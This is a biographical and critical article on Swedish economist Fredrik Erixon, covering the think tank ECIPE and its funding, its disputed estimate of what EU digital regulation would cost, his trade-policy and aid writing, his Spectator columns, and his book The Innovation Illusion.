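# Fredrik Erixon: Swedish economist and co-founder of the think tank ECIPE

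## Education, early posts and the founding of ECIPE

Fredrik Erixon is a Swedish economist and writer. In 2006 he and the academic Razeen Sally founded the European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a Brussels think tank on trade and economic policy, where he has worked ever since. He has written policy papers and magazine columns on trade, and has written extensively about the EU's rules for digital markets and artificial intelligence. He also wrote *The Innovation Illusion*, a book on why innovation has slowed, with Björn Weigel.

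### Studies and early career

Most of what is in print about Erixon's life before ECIPE comes from one paragraph, which appears in full in Advocata's *Fredrik Erixon*, a profile on the Sri Lankan think tank's site. He studied at Oxford, the London School of Economics and Uppsala, and started out as an economist in the Swedish Prime Minister's Office. He later worked as an economist at the World Bank and as an emerging-market analyst at JP Morgan. Before ECIPE he was chief economist of the Swedish think tank Timbro and an adviser to the British government. MedTech Europe, a trade body for medical devices, prints the same text in its own profile, *Fredrik Erixon*, including the line about ECIPE becoming "one of Brussels leading research-based institutes". The text seems to be one that Erixon or ECIPE sends to hosts and publishers, so the two profiles don't independently confirm each other.

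The paragraph gives no years, degrees or subjects, and the order of the universities is unclear. It lists Oxford first and Uppsala last, though a Swede would more likely have begun at Uppsala. Convoco calls him *Dr Frederik Erixon* but doesn't name a thesis or a university for the doctorate. The other profiles leave the title out, and it is safer to do the same.

His early jobs are no better documented. The Martens Centre, the think tank of Europe's centre-right parties, calls him a "macro-analyst" at JP Morgan in its profile *Fredrik Erixon*, which fits with analysing emerging markets. It also lists consulting for governments, ministries and international organisations. IMH, a Cypriot conference organiser, mentions business consulting and academia but names no employer for either. It credits him with earlier books on the history of political ideas, on social capital and growth, and on international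 economic policy. None of these profiles identifies the British department he advised or gives the dates or subject of that work.

Timbro is the early post that bears most plainly on his later work. Its mission, according to EPICENTER's *Key people*, is to promote "free markets, free enterprise, individual liberty and a free society", and Erixon's writing since has kept close to that programme. (Dick Erixon, the Swedish member of the European Parliament who also once worked at Timbro, is a different person.)

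According to Erixon's standard biography, the Financial Times ranked him among the 30 most influential people in Brussels in 2010. The profiles that repeat this claim don't give the article's headline, its full date or his place on the list, and the original article has not been found. The ranking may well be real, but the only evidence found for it is his own biography.

### What ECIPE is for and who runs it

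The biographies do not explain why Erixon and Sally started a think tank. ECIPE's statement of aims, reproduced in On Think Tanks' directory entry *European Centre on the International Political Economy*, comes closest to a reason. In it, ECIPE complained that Europe largely lacks a "culture of evaluation" and proposed to weigh the costs and benefits of international economic policy and publish the results in short, readable form. It also said it started from the "classical tradition of free trade and an open world economic order". These two commitments can conflict, since an institute that starts from free trade already has a view on how the evaluation should come out.

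ECIPE is small. On Think Tanks counts 16 staff in 2025, up from 14 in 2023, compared with an average of 36 for think tanks in Belgium. It also counts 29 ECIPE publications in 2024. ECIPE's *People* page has listed about a dozen resident staff, mostly economists, and twice as many outside fellows and associates. Sally is one of the outsiders, and the World Economic Forum's *European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE)* page describes him as an associate professor in Singapore. The long list of advisers includes many former officials of the World Trade Organization and of GATT, the treaty system that preceded it, as well as academics such as Paul Collier and Douglas Irwin and a few executives from banking and pharmaceuticals. Weigel, the co-author of *The Innovation Illusion*, sits on a smaller group chaired by Maria Rankka.

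Most profiles call Erixon "the Director" of ECIPE, while On Think Tanks names Matthias Bauer as its leader for 2023, 2024 and 2025. ECIPE's documents largely explain the difference, because the institute has given the title of director to several people. Its press release for Lee-Makiyama and Gopalakrishnan's *Economic Costs of Ex ante Regulations* (2020) calls Hosuk Lee-Makiyama Director, and its release for a May 2022 paper by Erixon, van der Marel and Guinea (2022) calls Erixon "a Director". Bauer has the title in a policy brief by Bauer, du Roy and Sharma (2023) and in the October 2025 release for *What About Us?*, by Bauer and Pandya (2025). The *People* page also gives it to Sally, and the South African Institute of International Affairs calls Erixon "co-director" on its page *Fredrik Erixon*.

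"Co-founder and a director" is the best-supported description of Erixon's role. The sequence suggests that he once ran ECIPE and that Bauer now leads it day to day, though no ECIPE announcement of a handover has been found. EconPapers, an index of economics papers, still listed ECIPE as his workplace in January 2026.

There is no published job description for Erixon's directorship, but other sources show some of what it involved. LobbyFacts, a site that republishes entries from the EU's lobbying register, lists him as "Chef" (Swedish for head), as the person legally responsible for ECIPE and as the person in charge of its relations with the EU. The same entry puts the head office in Stockholm, not Brussels. Erixon also started projects: the Martens Centre credits him with initiating a Transatlantic Task Force on Trade and Investment in 2011, and *Fredrik Erixon*, in the European affairs magazine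 Encompass, calls him founding director of ECIPE's Five Freedoms Project. He continued to write research papers himself, which is presumably a large part of the job at an institute of this size.

### Who pays

Public information about ECIPE's finances is patchy. On Think Tanks gives a single figure, $859,771 for 2020, which is about a tenth of the Belgian average. LobbyFacts' *European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE)* reports that ECIPE joined the EU register in October 2019. ECIPE declared seven full-time staff and no lobbying costs, and noted in Swedish that it does not lobby. The register contained limited information on funding, and ALTER-EU, an alliance that campaigns for lobbying transparency, asked the European Commission to change it so that think tanks would have to reveal who finances them.

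Some of ECIPE's money comes from companies with an interest in the subjects it studies. *What About Us?* (2025), its consumer survey critical of EU platform rules, thanks "industry partners" for their support without naming them in that notice. The 2020 study that Lee-Makiyama wrote with Badri Narayanan Gopalakrishnan thanks Google's EU office but does not say how much Google paid. ECIPE's yearly budget is under a million dollars, so even one commissioned paper could matter.

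### The €85 billion estimate

That study led to the best-known dispute over ECIPE's work, which involves EU digital law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, governs how organisations collect and use personal data. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 places standing obligations on the largest online platforms, such as a ban on favouring their own products in search results. The AI Act of 2024 sets duties according to the risk of an AI system, with the strictest for uses such as hiring and policing, and adds rules for general-purpose models. Bruegel, another Brussels economics think tank, describes EU digital laws as precautionary because they limit companies in advance (*ex ante*). Competition law has traditionally applied after the fact (*ex post*), once an authority has found harm.

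On 30 October 2020, ECIPE published its estimate of what the Commission's planned "Digital Services Act" package would cost. No draft of the DMA existed yet. The Commission presented the package on 15 December as two proposals, the DMA and a separate law on illegal content and platform accountability. Erixon was not an author and is responsible for the study only as a head of ECIPE.

Lee-Makiyama and Gopalakrishnan first looked for a sector that the EU had already moved from ex post to ex ante rules. They chose telecoms, where they dated the change to a 2015 regulation. Using Eurostat data by sector and country for 2010 to 2017, they estimated total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain. They then regressed productivity on turnover, firm size and a dummy variable marking the regulated sector in 2015–2017. The dummy's coefficient was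 negative and statistically significant at the 5% level. In a parallel regression on labour productivity, the effect was not significant, and they dropped it.

The next step carried the telecoms result over to the rest of the economy. For each country and sector the authors computed, in essence:

*productivity shock = (dummy coefficient ÷ the country's 2015 productivity in information and communication) × the share of the sector that depends on data or online services*

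They fed these shocks into GTAP, a standard trade model that calculates how a change in one sector affects prices, output and trade elsewhere. The model estimated a fall of 0.5% in EU GDP, or €85 billion, along with €101 billion in lost consumer welfare and a 0.9% drop in employment. Critics usually quote the drop in employment as 2 million jobs, as does *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies. That is a fair conversion, since 0.9% of the EU's roughly 200 million workers is about 1.8 million.

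The headline numbers are less reliable than their precision suggests. The GDP of the 27 member states was about €13.5 trillion in 2018, the study's base year, and half a per cent of that is nearer €67 billion than €85 billion. The study also says the loss would wipe out the gains from every free trade agreement the EU had signed, which it puts at about 0.3% of GDP. A third of that total wrongly comes from the deal with the South American bloc Mercosur, which the EU had not signed in 2020.

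The paper's assumptions are a more serious problem. The whole estimate depends on one sector over three years, so the coefficient would also include the effect of anything else that lowered measured productivity in telecoms between 2015 and 2017. The paper cites the regression's close fit to the data (an adjusted R² of 97%), but a close fit does not show that regulation caused the fall. It then assumes that the platform rules would be "of similar scale and effect" to the telecoms ones, which nobody could have checked in October 2020 because the text of the rules had not been published. The paper also says that ex ante rules "paralyse" innovation, although its regressions contain no measure of innovation.

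The study's version of GTAP also assumes perfect competition, meaning that no firm has any power over its market. This is probably the most damaging assumption, because the Commission's case for the DMA was that a few platforms have such power and use it against the businesses that depend on them. A model without market power cannot show a gain from curbing it, so the rules could only appear as a cost. ECIPE's founding complaint was that Europe does too little to weigh the benefits of regulation against its costs. The press release promises to contrast "the benefits and costs" of ex ante regulation, but the calculation covers only the costs.

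The authors were open about several of these choices. They argued that their figure was if anything too low, because the old American tables behind their sector weights understate how much business now runs online. That point about the weights is fair, but it supports their figure only if the telecoms estimate was sound.

The best-known rebuttal came from Tommaso Valletti, an economics professor. Van Dorpe's *Maverick economist Tommaso Valletti* credits him with being among the first to raise the alarm about the tech giants, when he was chief economist of the Commission's competition department. *The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy and colleagues, 2021), a report by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, says that Valletti analysed the study and called it "ridiculous". SOMO says that he "quickly debunked" it. Neither account gives his reasoning, and a one-word verdict is weak evidence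 even from someone with his background. The study's own description of its model is the better reason to disregard the €85 billion figure.

Bank and colleagues were at least as interested in the timing. A Google strategy paper on the planned rules, leaked that same October, cited a need to "reset the political narrative" and listed think-tank publications among the key moments of the campaign. Reuters had the ECIPE study before its release and named Google as sponsor in a report that The Financial Express carried. ECIPE's paper also acknowledged the funding, but its press release did not mention Google. None of this proves that Google shaped the findings. ECIPE was also far from the centre of the network that the campaigners mapped, and was not among the four groups with the most links to big technology firms, which included Bruegel.

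ECIPE does not seem to have answered Valletti directly. Its closest reply came five years later in a general notice in *What About Us?*. *What About Us?* says that industry partners "neither influence nor have veto power over our findings" and that ECIPE keeps to its principles when theirs differ. There is no particular reason to doubt this. Erixon and Sally had committed ECIPE to open markets in 2006, long before anyone drafted the DMA, and its economists' suspicion of regulation hardly depended on Google. But SOMO's objection is that companies pay for research at institutes whose analysis will generally support them, even though each institute may sincerely believe what it publishes. Choosing a sympathetic institute gives a sponsor influence without a veto, so the useful safeguard is to name the sponsor. ECIPE did this in the 2020 paper but not in the 2025 notice.

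## Trade policy writing and magazine columns

Erixon argued for open trade before he co-founded ECIPE, and he came to the subject through foreign aid. His *Poverty and Recovery* (2003), an article in the journal Economic Affairs, starts from the standard theory that poor countries earn too little to save and invest enough to grow, and that aid can break this cycle. Erixon objected that aid to Kenya and Tanzania had multiplied without any growth in income per head. This is too strong for Kenya, where incomes rose in the first years after independence. He left open whether Uganda was a model for better aid or "just a rare occasion of aid-induced behavioural change".

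Two years later, as Timbro's chief economist, he was less tentative. In a Swedish briefing for the G8 summit of July 2005, Erixon (2005) wrote that the more aid a country receives, the more slowly it reforms. Erixon's *Aid & development* (2005), a 30-page paper for the International Policy Network, took up the missing-investment theory again. The clearest short version of his argument is Erixon's *Why Aid Doesn't Work* (2005), written for the BBC's website. He wrote that Africa had received more than $1 trillion in fifty years, and that by the early 1990s aid came to nearly 20% of its GDP, while growth per head had fallen. Governments had spent the money on running costs and state-owned companies, which became "arenas of corruption". But he blamed economic policy most. Asian countries had opened up to trade and foreign investment, while many African governments closed their borders with the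 donors' approval. He advised rich countries to end development aid, apart from temporary help for reformers, and to open their markets to poor countries' exports immediately.

The aid figures don't prove his point, because donors also give more to countries that are doing badly. The Asian comparison has problems too, because South Korea and Taiwan received a great deal of American aid in the 1950s, and both protected their own industries while they promoted exports.

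### Creeping protectionism

When the financial crisis broke in September 2008, Erixon and Sally thought the 1970s were a better guide than the 1930s, though many people feared a repeat of the 1930s tariff wars. They made the comparison in newspaper articles and then at length in a World Economics article, *The Return of the 1970s?* (2010). ECIPE published the argument as a working paper, *Trade, Globalisation and Emerging Protectionism Since the Crisis* (2010).

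In Erixon and Sally's account, protectionism starts with domestic policy. In a crisis, governments rescue banks and manufacturers and spend heavily to keep up demand. Erixon and Sally put the cost of financial bailouts in high-income countries at 28% of GDP in 2008. The rescues distort prices and let officials choose who gets help. Firms that receive it become less willing to adjust to foreign competition, and then ask for protection from imports as well. Much of the new protection takes the form of subsidies and product standards, because WTO rules are strict on tariffs but weak on these. Erixon and Sally therefore scorned "Keynes at home and Smith abroad", the idea that a government can intervene heavily in its own economy and still keep its borders open to trade.

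Erixon and Sally draw their evidence from the 1970s, when governments responded to the oil shocks with subsidies, price controls and bailouts. British Steel's subsidies averaged 40% of its export price through the 1970s and into the 1980s. Protectionism followed, often as "voluntary" export restraints, under which exporting countries such as Japan agreed to limit their sales abroad. Erixon and Sally cite a count of 137 such agreements in 1986–87, of which 52 protected the European Community and 45 the United States. The French government also required Japanese video recorders to enter the country through Poitiers, an inland town.

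Erixon and Sally expected tariffs to stay low because companies now spread production over several countries, so a tariff war would hurt a government's own manufacturers. In *Save us from Protection* (2009), they wrote that even "the most bone-headed legislator" understood this. Erixon was a little less sure at a German conference that March. In his slides, *World Trade and Trade Policy* (2009), he ruled out a spiral of tariff increases but added "my famous last words?"

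He and Sally were inconsistent about how much the WTO helped. Erixon's slides list its agreements as a restraint on tariffs. In the 2010 paper, they count multilateral rules among the defences against a trade war, but a few pages later they call the WTO's and G20's claim to have held protectionism back "empty". Tariff figures in the slides give good reason to doubt that the WTO helped much. India had agreed to cap its tariffs on manufactures at an average of 35% and was charging 16%, while Indonesia had a cap of 36% and was charging 7%. Both could have at least doubled their tariffs without breaking WTO rules.

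The early data were ambiguous. Erixon and Sally report WTO figures showing that new restrictions in 2009 affected at most 1% of world trade in goods. Global Trade Alert, an independent monitoring project, counted 297 discriminatory measures in a year, six for every one that opened trade. Erixon and Sally leaned towards Global Trade Alert's count. But a third of the measures it counted were bailouts, which in their theory cause later protectionism, so the total cannot also be evidence that this protectionism had arrived.

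The forecast did well at first. *Protectionist Responses to the Crisis*, a Banque de France working paper, found only a moderate rise in trade restrictions. It also found that public pressure for protection had been growing since the mid-2000s, which suggests the bailouts were not its main source. Trade slowed, as the two men had predicted, and Dadush (2022), in *Deglobalisation and protectionism*, describes the slowdown after the crisis as persistent. But a slowdown can have many causes, including weak investment and China's shift to making more of its own parts.

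Some of their narrower warnings have held up very well. Erixon and Sally (2008) expected Europe and America to put a price on carbon at home and then try to impose similar costs on imports, above all from China. The EU now does this through its carbon border levy, whose charges apply to imports from 2026. In the 2010 paper, they also warned that China's investment boom could send surplus manufactured goods into Western markets and provoke retaliation. In 2024, both the United States and the EU raised duties on Chinese electric cars. American subsidies for green technology in 2022 favoured domestic production, much as Erixon and Sally had feared in the 2010 paper.

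Their prediction that a 1930s-style trade war was unlikely "anytime soon" held for about eight years, until the United States and China began raising duties on each other's goods in 2018. In April 2025 the United States put tariffs on goods from almost every country. American and Chinese duties on each other's goods passed 100% within days, before a truce in May. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that rested on emergency powers, and the administration turned to other trade laws.

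Supply chains made these tariffs expensive for American manufacturers, as Erixon and Sally had predicted, but the United States imposed them anyway. One reason is that the 2009 argument relied on legislators, but Congress had long ago given much of its tariff power to the president. The bailout mechanism doesn't explain much here either, since the tariffs had more to do with trade deficits and rivalry with China than with industries rescued in 2008. Other governments behaved more as the two had expected. China and Canada retaliated, but the EU suspended its planned countermeasures and many countries negotiated.

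### A transatlantic free-trade deal

By 2010 the Doha Round, the WTO's negotiations on a new global agreement, was stuck, and Erixon turned to trade between the EU and the United States. *A Transatlantic Zero Agreement* (Erixon and Bauer, 2010) estimated what the two would gain from abolishing all tariffs on each other's goods. It distinguished static gains, the immediate effect of removing the tariffs, from dynamic gains, which also include higher productivity and lower costs of moving goods across the border.

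| | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDP | 0.01% | 0.32–0.47% |
| US GDP | 0.15% | 0.99–1.33% |
| EU exports to the US | 7% | about 18% |
| US exports to the EU | 8% | 17% |

Almost all of the European gain is dynamic. Erixon and Bauer had reasons to expect a productivity effect. European and American firms sell each other similar products, so lower tariffs would sharpen competition, and about a third of the trade takes place inside companies, where a tariff works as a tax on internal transfers. But tariffs were already low, and the result depends on the assumed size of these effects. In a later estimate published by the World Economic Forum (2014), other economists put the gain at about 0.3% of GDP for each side. They modelled a broader agreement that ended tariffs and also cut non-tariff barriers by 25%, yet their estimate for the United States was less than a third of Erixon and Bauer's.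 Two business groups, the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise and the US Chamber of Commerce, helped pay for Erixon and Bauer's 2010 study.

The political argument was more original than the numbers. Erixon and Bauer wrote that countries liberalise "for reasons of profit and fear", and that countries no longer feared being left out. In the 1960s, European integration had frightened the United States into seeking worldwide tariff cuts. In the 1990s, the EU's single market and the North American Free Trade Agreement had helped to rescue the previous round of global talks. A transatlantic deal could give the WTO a similar push. This answered the usual objection that a pact between the two richest markets would kill the Doha Round.

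Erixon then helped build a campaign around the idea. In May 2011 ECIPE and the German Marshall Fund, an American foundation, launched the Transatlantic Task Force on Trade and Investment. Sweden's trade minister, Ewa Björling, chaired it with Jim Kolbe, a former US congressman. Its members included a former US trade representative and Facebook's head of EU policy, and Erixon was one of four rapporteurs. The Swedish foreign ministry provided the base funding, and the two host institutes, a foundation and the two business groups that had supported the 2010 study contributed more. In a paper for the project, *Ideas for new transatlantic initiatives on trade*, Erixon and his colleague Lisa Brandt argued that only outside pressure seemed able to save the Doha round.

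The Transatlantic Task Force on Trade and Investment's *A New Era for Transatlantic Trade Leadership* (2012) went well beyond tariffs. It recommended:

- an end to tariffs on substantially all trade between the two, with talks on other barriers sector by sector
- substantial liberalisation of services, with few exclusions
- an agreement to open government contracts to each other's firms
- an investment treaty, though the members doubted that an early one could remove many restrictions

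Other countries could join later if they made the same commitments. Erixon's *Transatlantic Free Trade*, a May 2012 paper for the Martens Centre, repeated the case and added the argument that Europe and America could use their joint economic weight as leverage over emerging economies.

Governments soon took up much of this programme. The US-EU High Level Working Group's *Final Report* of 2013 recommended eliminating all duties on bilateral trade, and negotiations on a Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP) began that summer. It is hard to say how much the Task Force contributed, because the two sides had already set up the working group in November 2011, three months before the Task Force reported. According to SIEPS's *A Brief on the Politics and Economics of the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership* (2016), old plans for a transatlantic agreement resurfaced when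 the EU reconsidered its moratorium on bilateral deals, and seven years of dialogue and assessments followed before leaders announced the talks.

The TTIP talks stalled in 2016 amid public opposition in Europe and the election of Donald Trump, and in 2019 the EU declared its negotiating mandate obsolete. Erixon had warned that other countries should fear TTIP's failure more than its success, because the EU and the United States would be less willing to lead on trade if it failed. That looks right, although the failure was as much a result of their reluctance as a cause of it. The deal they reached in July 2025 was close to the opposite of his zero agreement. The EU promised to drop its tariffs on American industrial goods and accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its own. Erixon has also written a paper on how supply chains tie the two economies together, which is listed on the website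 of ISDP, a Stockholm institute.

### The Spectator

Erixon's columns for The Spectator, a conservative British weekly, are looser and funnier than his policy papers, and trade is only one of their subjects. He often writes from Uppsala, where he lives, and calls himself a europhile. Unlike much of the British right, he opposed Brexit, and he wrote that Boris Johnson and his allies were "talking nonsense" about trade policy. But when Theresa May began the exit talks in 2017, he also rejected the Brussels view that Britain could get nothing worthwhile. He predicted a free-trade deal, which the two sides reached in December 2020, after the original two-year timetable had run out.

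His other subject is the decline of Europe's established parties. In *Why the right is losing its way*, Erixon argued that voters still wanted individual liberty and lower taxes but that conservative parties had stopped offering them. His example was Fredrik Reinfeldt, the Swedish prime minister who began by cutting taxes, drifted towards his opponents' policies and lost. This explanation suits Erixon's free-market views, but it fits badly with the success of nationalist parties that campaigned mainly on immigration. He has no sympathy for those parties, and called Alternative für Deutschland home to a "cabal of crackpots and right-wing extremists".

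Erixon was sceptical of euro crisis summits and distrusted each announced breakthrough. He wrote that eurozone committees "keep minutes but lose hours". His scepticism served him well until July 2015, when Greek voters rejected the terms of a bailout. Erixon wrote that the result had made it "close to impossible" for other governments to lend Greece more money, but they agreed a third bailout the following month.

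Erixon's spring 2020 columns on Covid-19 were his riskiest. In *No lockdown, please, we're Swedish*, he described life in Sweden as "surprisingly ordinary" while other countries shut down. Two weeks later he wrote that the Swedish experiment "looks like it's paying off", with cities, schools and restaurants still open. However, upper secondary schools had moved to distance teaching, and the government had banned gatherings of more than 50 people. A third column covered the crisis in care homes. Sweden then had about 2,020 deaths, and he wrote that the steep rise some had feared had not come and that infections were slowly falling.

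He declared success too early. Sweden's death toll passed 5,000 by the end of June 2020, and that year Covid killed several times as many people per head in Sweden as in Norway or Finland. The policy looks much better over a longer period. Sweden's excess deaths for 2020–2022, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years, were among the lowest in Europe. Its official Corona Commission concluded in 2022 that the country had been broadly right to avoid a lockdown, but that the government should have taken stronger measures sooner. The commission had already found that Sweden failed to protect its elderly, which Erixon wrote about in his care-home column.

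## The Innovation Illusion: why Erixon and Weigel think capitalism has slowed

In his trade writing, Erixon mostly blamed governments for slow growth. In *The Innovation Illusion* (Yale University Press, 2016), he and Björn Weigel, a business strategist who has invested in start-ups, gave companies a large share of the blame. They argue that Europe and America produce plenty of inventions but few products that overturn a market, because big firms avoid disruption and governments make it hard for newcomers to disrupt markets.

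The book depends on a distinction between inventing something and getting people to use it. *Why Innovation Isn't Enough*, an excerpt published in MIT Sloan Management Review, argues that an invention does little for the economy until firms and people adopt it widely. A new surgical method helps patients only once hospitals have retrained their staff. Google had almost unlimited money and publicity for its Glass headset, but stopped production within a year because too few people bought it. Electronic wallets didn't displace the credit card companies, which had spent decades winning over shops and customers. Many wallet firms ended up working with the card companies instead.

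These stories show that adoption is hard, but not that it has become harder, as Erixon and Weigel argue. To support that claim, they use statistics on firms. In their 2017 essay *Capitalism without Capitalists*, which restates much of the book in the journal American Affairs, they report that old firms employed 65% of American workers in 1987 and 80% in 2012. Fewer firms start up each year and fewer close. Erixon told Japan SPOTLIGHT, a Japanese economics magazine, that this points to weaker competition, and that European productivity growth had lost about a percentage point every decade since the 1970s.

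Erixon and Weigel blame "Four Horsemen of capitalist decline": institutional ownership, managerialism, the later phase of globalisation and complex regulation.

### Institutional owners

Erixon and Weigel use the term "grey capitalism" for an economy in which pension funds, index funds and other institutions own most large companies on behalf of savers. Individuals held 84% of public stock in the 1960s and 40% in 2013, according to American Affairs. Vanguard, the index-fund company, was the largest shareholder in General Electric. It was spreading risk across the market, and neither it nor its twenty million savers had a plan for General Electric.

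An owner like this can't easily judge a manager's long-term plans, so it asks for the cash back. American firms kept 50–60% of their net income in the 1960s and less than 10% by the 2010s, and paid out the rest in dividends and share buybacks. A manager with a big idea must then raise money from outside investors who know little about the business, which gives projects with quick, predictable returns the advantage.

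One problem with this account is that shareholders can put the cash companies pay out into younger firms, which is where Erixon and Weigel want innovation to come from. They also wrongly claim that real research spending by American companies has trended downwards since the 1960s. The research that companies fund themselves has roughly doubled as a share of GDP since then, while government funding of company research has shrunk.

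The best direct test also goes against them. In *Innovation and Institutional Ownership*, Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales (2013) followed about 800 large American firms through the 1990s and counted each firm's patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. A firm with ten percentage points more institutional ownership had about 7% more of these weighted patents. Their explanation is nearly the reverse of the book's: institutions watch managers closely enough to tell bad luck from bad work, so a manager can take a risk without losing the job if it fails. In support of this, they found that chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs after a fall in profits when institutions owned more of the firm. Institutions might simply pick innovative firms, so they also looked at companies that joined the S&P 500, which pushes funds to buy their shares, and still found the effect.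 Bena, Ferreira and Matos (2013), in *Foreign Portfolio Investment and Corporate Innovation*, found a similar pattern for foreign institutions in 30 countries.

Part of the grey-capital argument survives. Aghion and colleagues found no link between innovation and ownership by funds that more or less follow an index, so Vanguard may be as passive an owner as Erixon and Weigel say. But this makes the type of institution important, and Weigel told the fund manager SKAGEN, in *Capitalism has run out of steam*, that the debate over active and passive management misses the point. The timing also fits the argument poorly, because institutions' average stake in the American sample rose from 40% to 50% between 1991 and 1999, just as American productivity growth was speeding up.

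### Cautious managers

The second cause follows from the first. Institutional owners like managers who deliver on schedule, and large companies have filled up with people whose work is planning and control. Erixon and Weigel write in American Affairs that the average executive had four to seven performance targets in 1955 and now has 25 to 40. They single out the compliance officer, whose job is to prevent errors, although people learn to run a new business largely by making them. Niklas Elert, an economist at a Stockholm research institute, explains in his review, *En inte så gyllene medelålder* (2017), that the people in charge at such firms lose little by stopping a new idea and gain even less by approving it.

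The book's main example is Nokia. According to Rees's Wall Street Journal review, *Bending the Arc of History* (2016), Erixon and Weigel blame Nokia's fall on its refusal to undercut its own successful phones, which left the way open for Apple.

The Nokia story is more convincing than the statistics. Managers received about 1,000 outside messages a year in 1970 and receive 30,000 now, but that is mostly because email costs nothing to send. Erixon and Weigel also cite the Boston Consulting Group for the claim that managers spend 40% of their time writing reports and 60% coordinating meetings, which would leave no time for any other work. None of these figures measures innovation, so they can't show that bureaucracy reduced it.

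### The second phase of globalisation

Erixon, a free-trader, counts globalisation among the causes of the slowdown, although he told Japan SPOTLIGHT that he was strongly in favour of it. He criticises the period since about 1980, when companies began to divide production among suppliers in many countries. This spread existing technology and raised productivity in poorer economies. But it also rewarded firms for running complicated supply networks, which, according to a passage Elert quotes from the book, requires technocrats more than entrepreneurs.

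Newcomers struggle because established firms control both the suppliers and the route to the customer, so an inventor often has to become a supplier to one of them or sell out to it. Radical new products are also harder to make when production depends on long contracts with outside companies that each specialise in one part.

The book's own best example weakens the second point. Apple entered the phone market in 2007 with no phone factories and relied on contract manufacturers in Asia, while Nokia made most of its phones itself. In that case, outsourcing helped the newcomer. The argument about buyouts is stronger, and competition authorities have since worried about the same thing.

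### Complex regulation

Erixon divides regulation into two kinds. The first is ordinary regulation that limits trade or competition. He told Japan SPOTLIGHT that these rules loosened until the late 1990s and have tightened since. That is doubtful, since the OECD's index of product-market regulation kept falling in most member countries after 1998.

He thinks the second kind, rules so complex or vague that a company can't tell what they allow, matters more. These rules affect new products most, because regulators have had decades to settle the standards for cars but have no fixed view of a new class of drug. A large firm can move its research to an area where the rules are clear, but a start-up with one product can't. Erixon says drug companies abandon promising compounds before the final stage of trials because they can't predict what the regulator will decide. In *Innovation and capitalism*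 (Erixon 2016), he also cites Uber's defeats in European taxi markets and the American government's refusal to let Amazon use delivery drones until it had written rules for them.

The uncertainty argument is the most persuasive of the four, and it recurs in his later work on EU digital law. But he supports it mainly with anecdotes, including the doubtful claim that penicillin in its first form would never win approval today. Regulators make exceptions when the need is great enough, as they did in 2020 when they cleared Covid-19 vaccines based on a new technology in under a year.

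### Robots and jobs

When the book appeared, many people feared that machines would soon put them out of work. A study by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne put 47% of American jobs at high risk from computers. ITIF (2017), an American technology think tank, complained that nearly every article on robots and jobs quoted this figure. Erixon thought the West should worry about "innovation famine rather than innovation feast". If robots were taking over, productivity would be rising fast, but it was hardly rising at all. He wrote that jobs would disappear, but through "innovation inertia".

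He was right that no wave of automation would come in the following few years. But inertia didn't destroy jobs either. By 2019, employment was at or near record levels in much of Europe and American unemployment was the lowest in fifty years, while productivity growth stayed weak.

AI is a harder test of the book's argument. Erixon told Japan SPOTLIGHT in December 2016 that nobody knew whether it would be "a really big thing", but he hoped it would. By late 2026, AI systems often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and over a billion people use them. Some studies find that young people in the most exposed occupations are doing worse in the job market, but employment has not collapsed overall. The book badly underestimated how quickly the technology would improve, though its doubts about mass unemployment have held up better.

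AI's arrival partly fits the book's argument. Google's researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, but a newcomer, OpenAI, released the chatbot that made them popular. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's money, much as Erixon said newcomers need incumbents. The spending that followed fits less well, because large listed companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres with very uncertain returns. Erixon and Weigel could count Google and Meta as exceptions, since their founders control them through special shares, but not Microsoft, which institutions mostly own.

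The book's forecast for driverless cars was too cautious. Erixon and Weigel noted that at most 20% of cars sold in 2015 had built-in connectivity, and cited a consultancy's view that nationwide infrastructure for self-driving might not exist before 2035. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to other American cities. Its cars navigate with their own sensors and maps, so they didn't have to wait for new roads. Still, the service took years to spread from city to city, which is the slow adoption Erixon and Weigel had in mind.

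### Reviews

The book received good reviews. The Financial Times included it in its business books of the year. The bookseller Abbey's reprints quotations from the publisher, which are all admiring, as publishers' selections usually are. Rees called the argument "refreshingly non-ideological" but wanted more real-life examples. Mann (2018), in *Best of the Month*, recommended it to innovators but warned that it might convince them their efforts were futile.

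Elert wrote the most useful review. He found the diagnosis exciting and well supported but the cure vague. The authors want to loosen the hold of grey capital and revive competition, which they admit could take a generation, and they end with a plea for tolerance of eccentric people. Their American Affairs essay is more specific. It recommends:

- shares with extra votes for founders and other active owners
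- a ban on sovereign wealth funds and other state investors holding voting shares in listed companies
- an end to tax rules that favour debt over equity

Facebook has been a partial test of the first proposal. Strong owners can make long-term bets, but the same control can let them persist with bad ones. After the company went public, Mark Zuckerberg held 18% of it but 57% of the votes, which later let him spend tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality, with few results so far.

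### Other explanations for slow growth

The American economist Robert Gordon praised *The Innovation Illusion* in a blurb on ECIPE's page for the book, although he is best known for a different theory. Gordon thinks that electricity, running water and the car changed life in ways that can happen only once, and that later inventions matter less. Tyler Cowen made a similar case in *The Great Stagnation* (2011), but he expected the slowdown to be a pause, and according to the Hudson Institute he saw it coming to an end by 2020. If ideas have run short, changing who owns companies won't help much. Recent progress in AI counts against the gloomier version of this theory, but it doesn't show that Erixon and Weigel are right.

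Other economists suspect that the statistics understate growth, because GDP leaves out most of the value of free services such as search and online maps. This probably explains only a little of the slowdown, which also hit countries with small technology sectors, and it can't explain the fall in start-ups.

Weak demand is a more serious rival explanation. Companies with too few customers have no reason to expand, so they pile up cash and buy back shares. Erixon and Weigel blame these same habits on grey owners, but much of their evidence comes from the years around the 2008 crisis, when demand was very weak. Still, American productivity growth had begun to slow by about 2005, so weak demand can't fully explain the slowdown.

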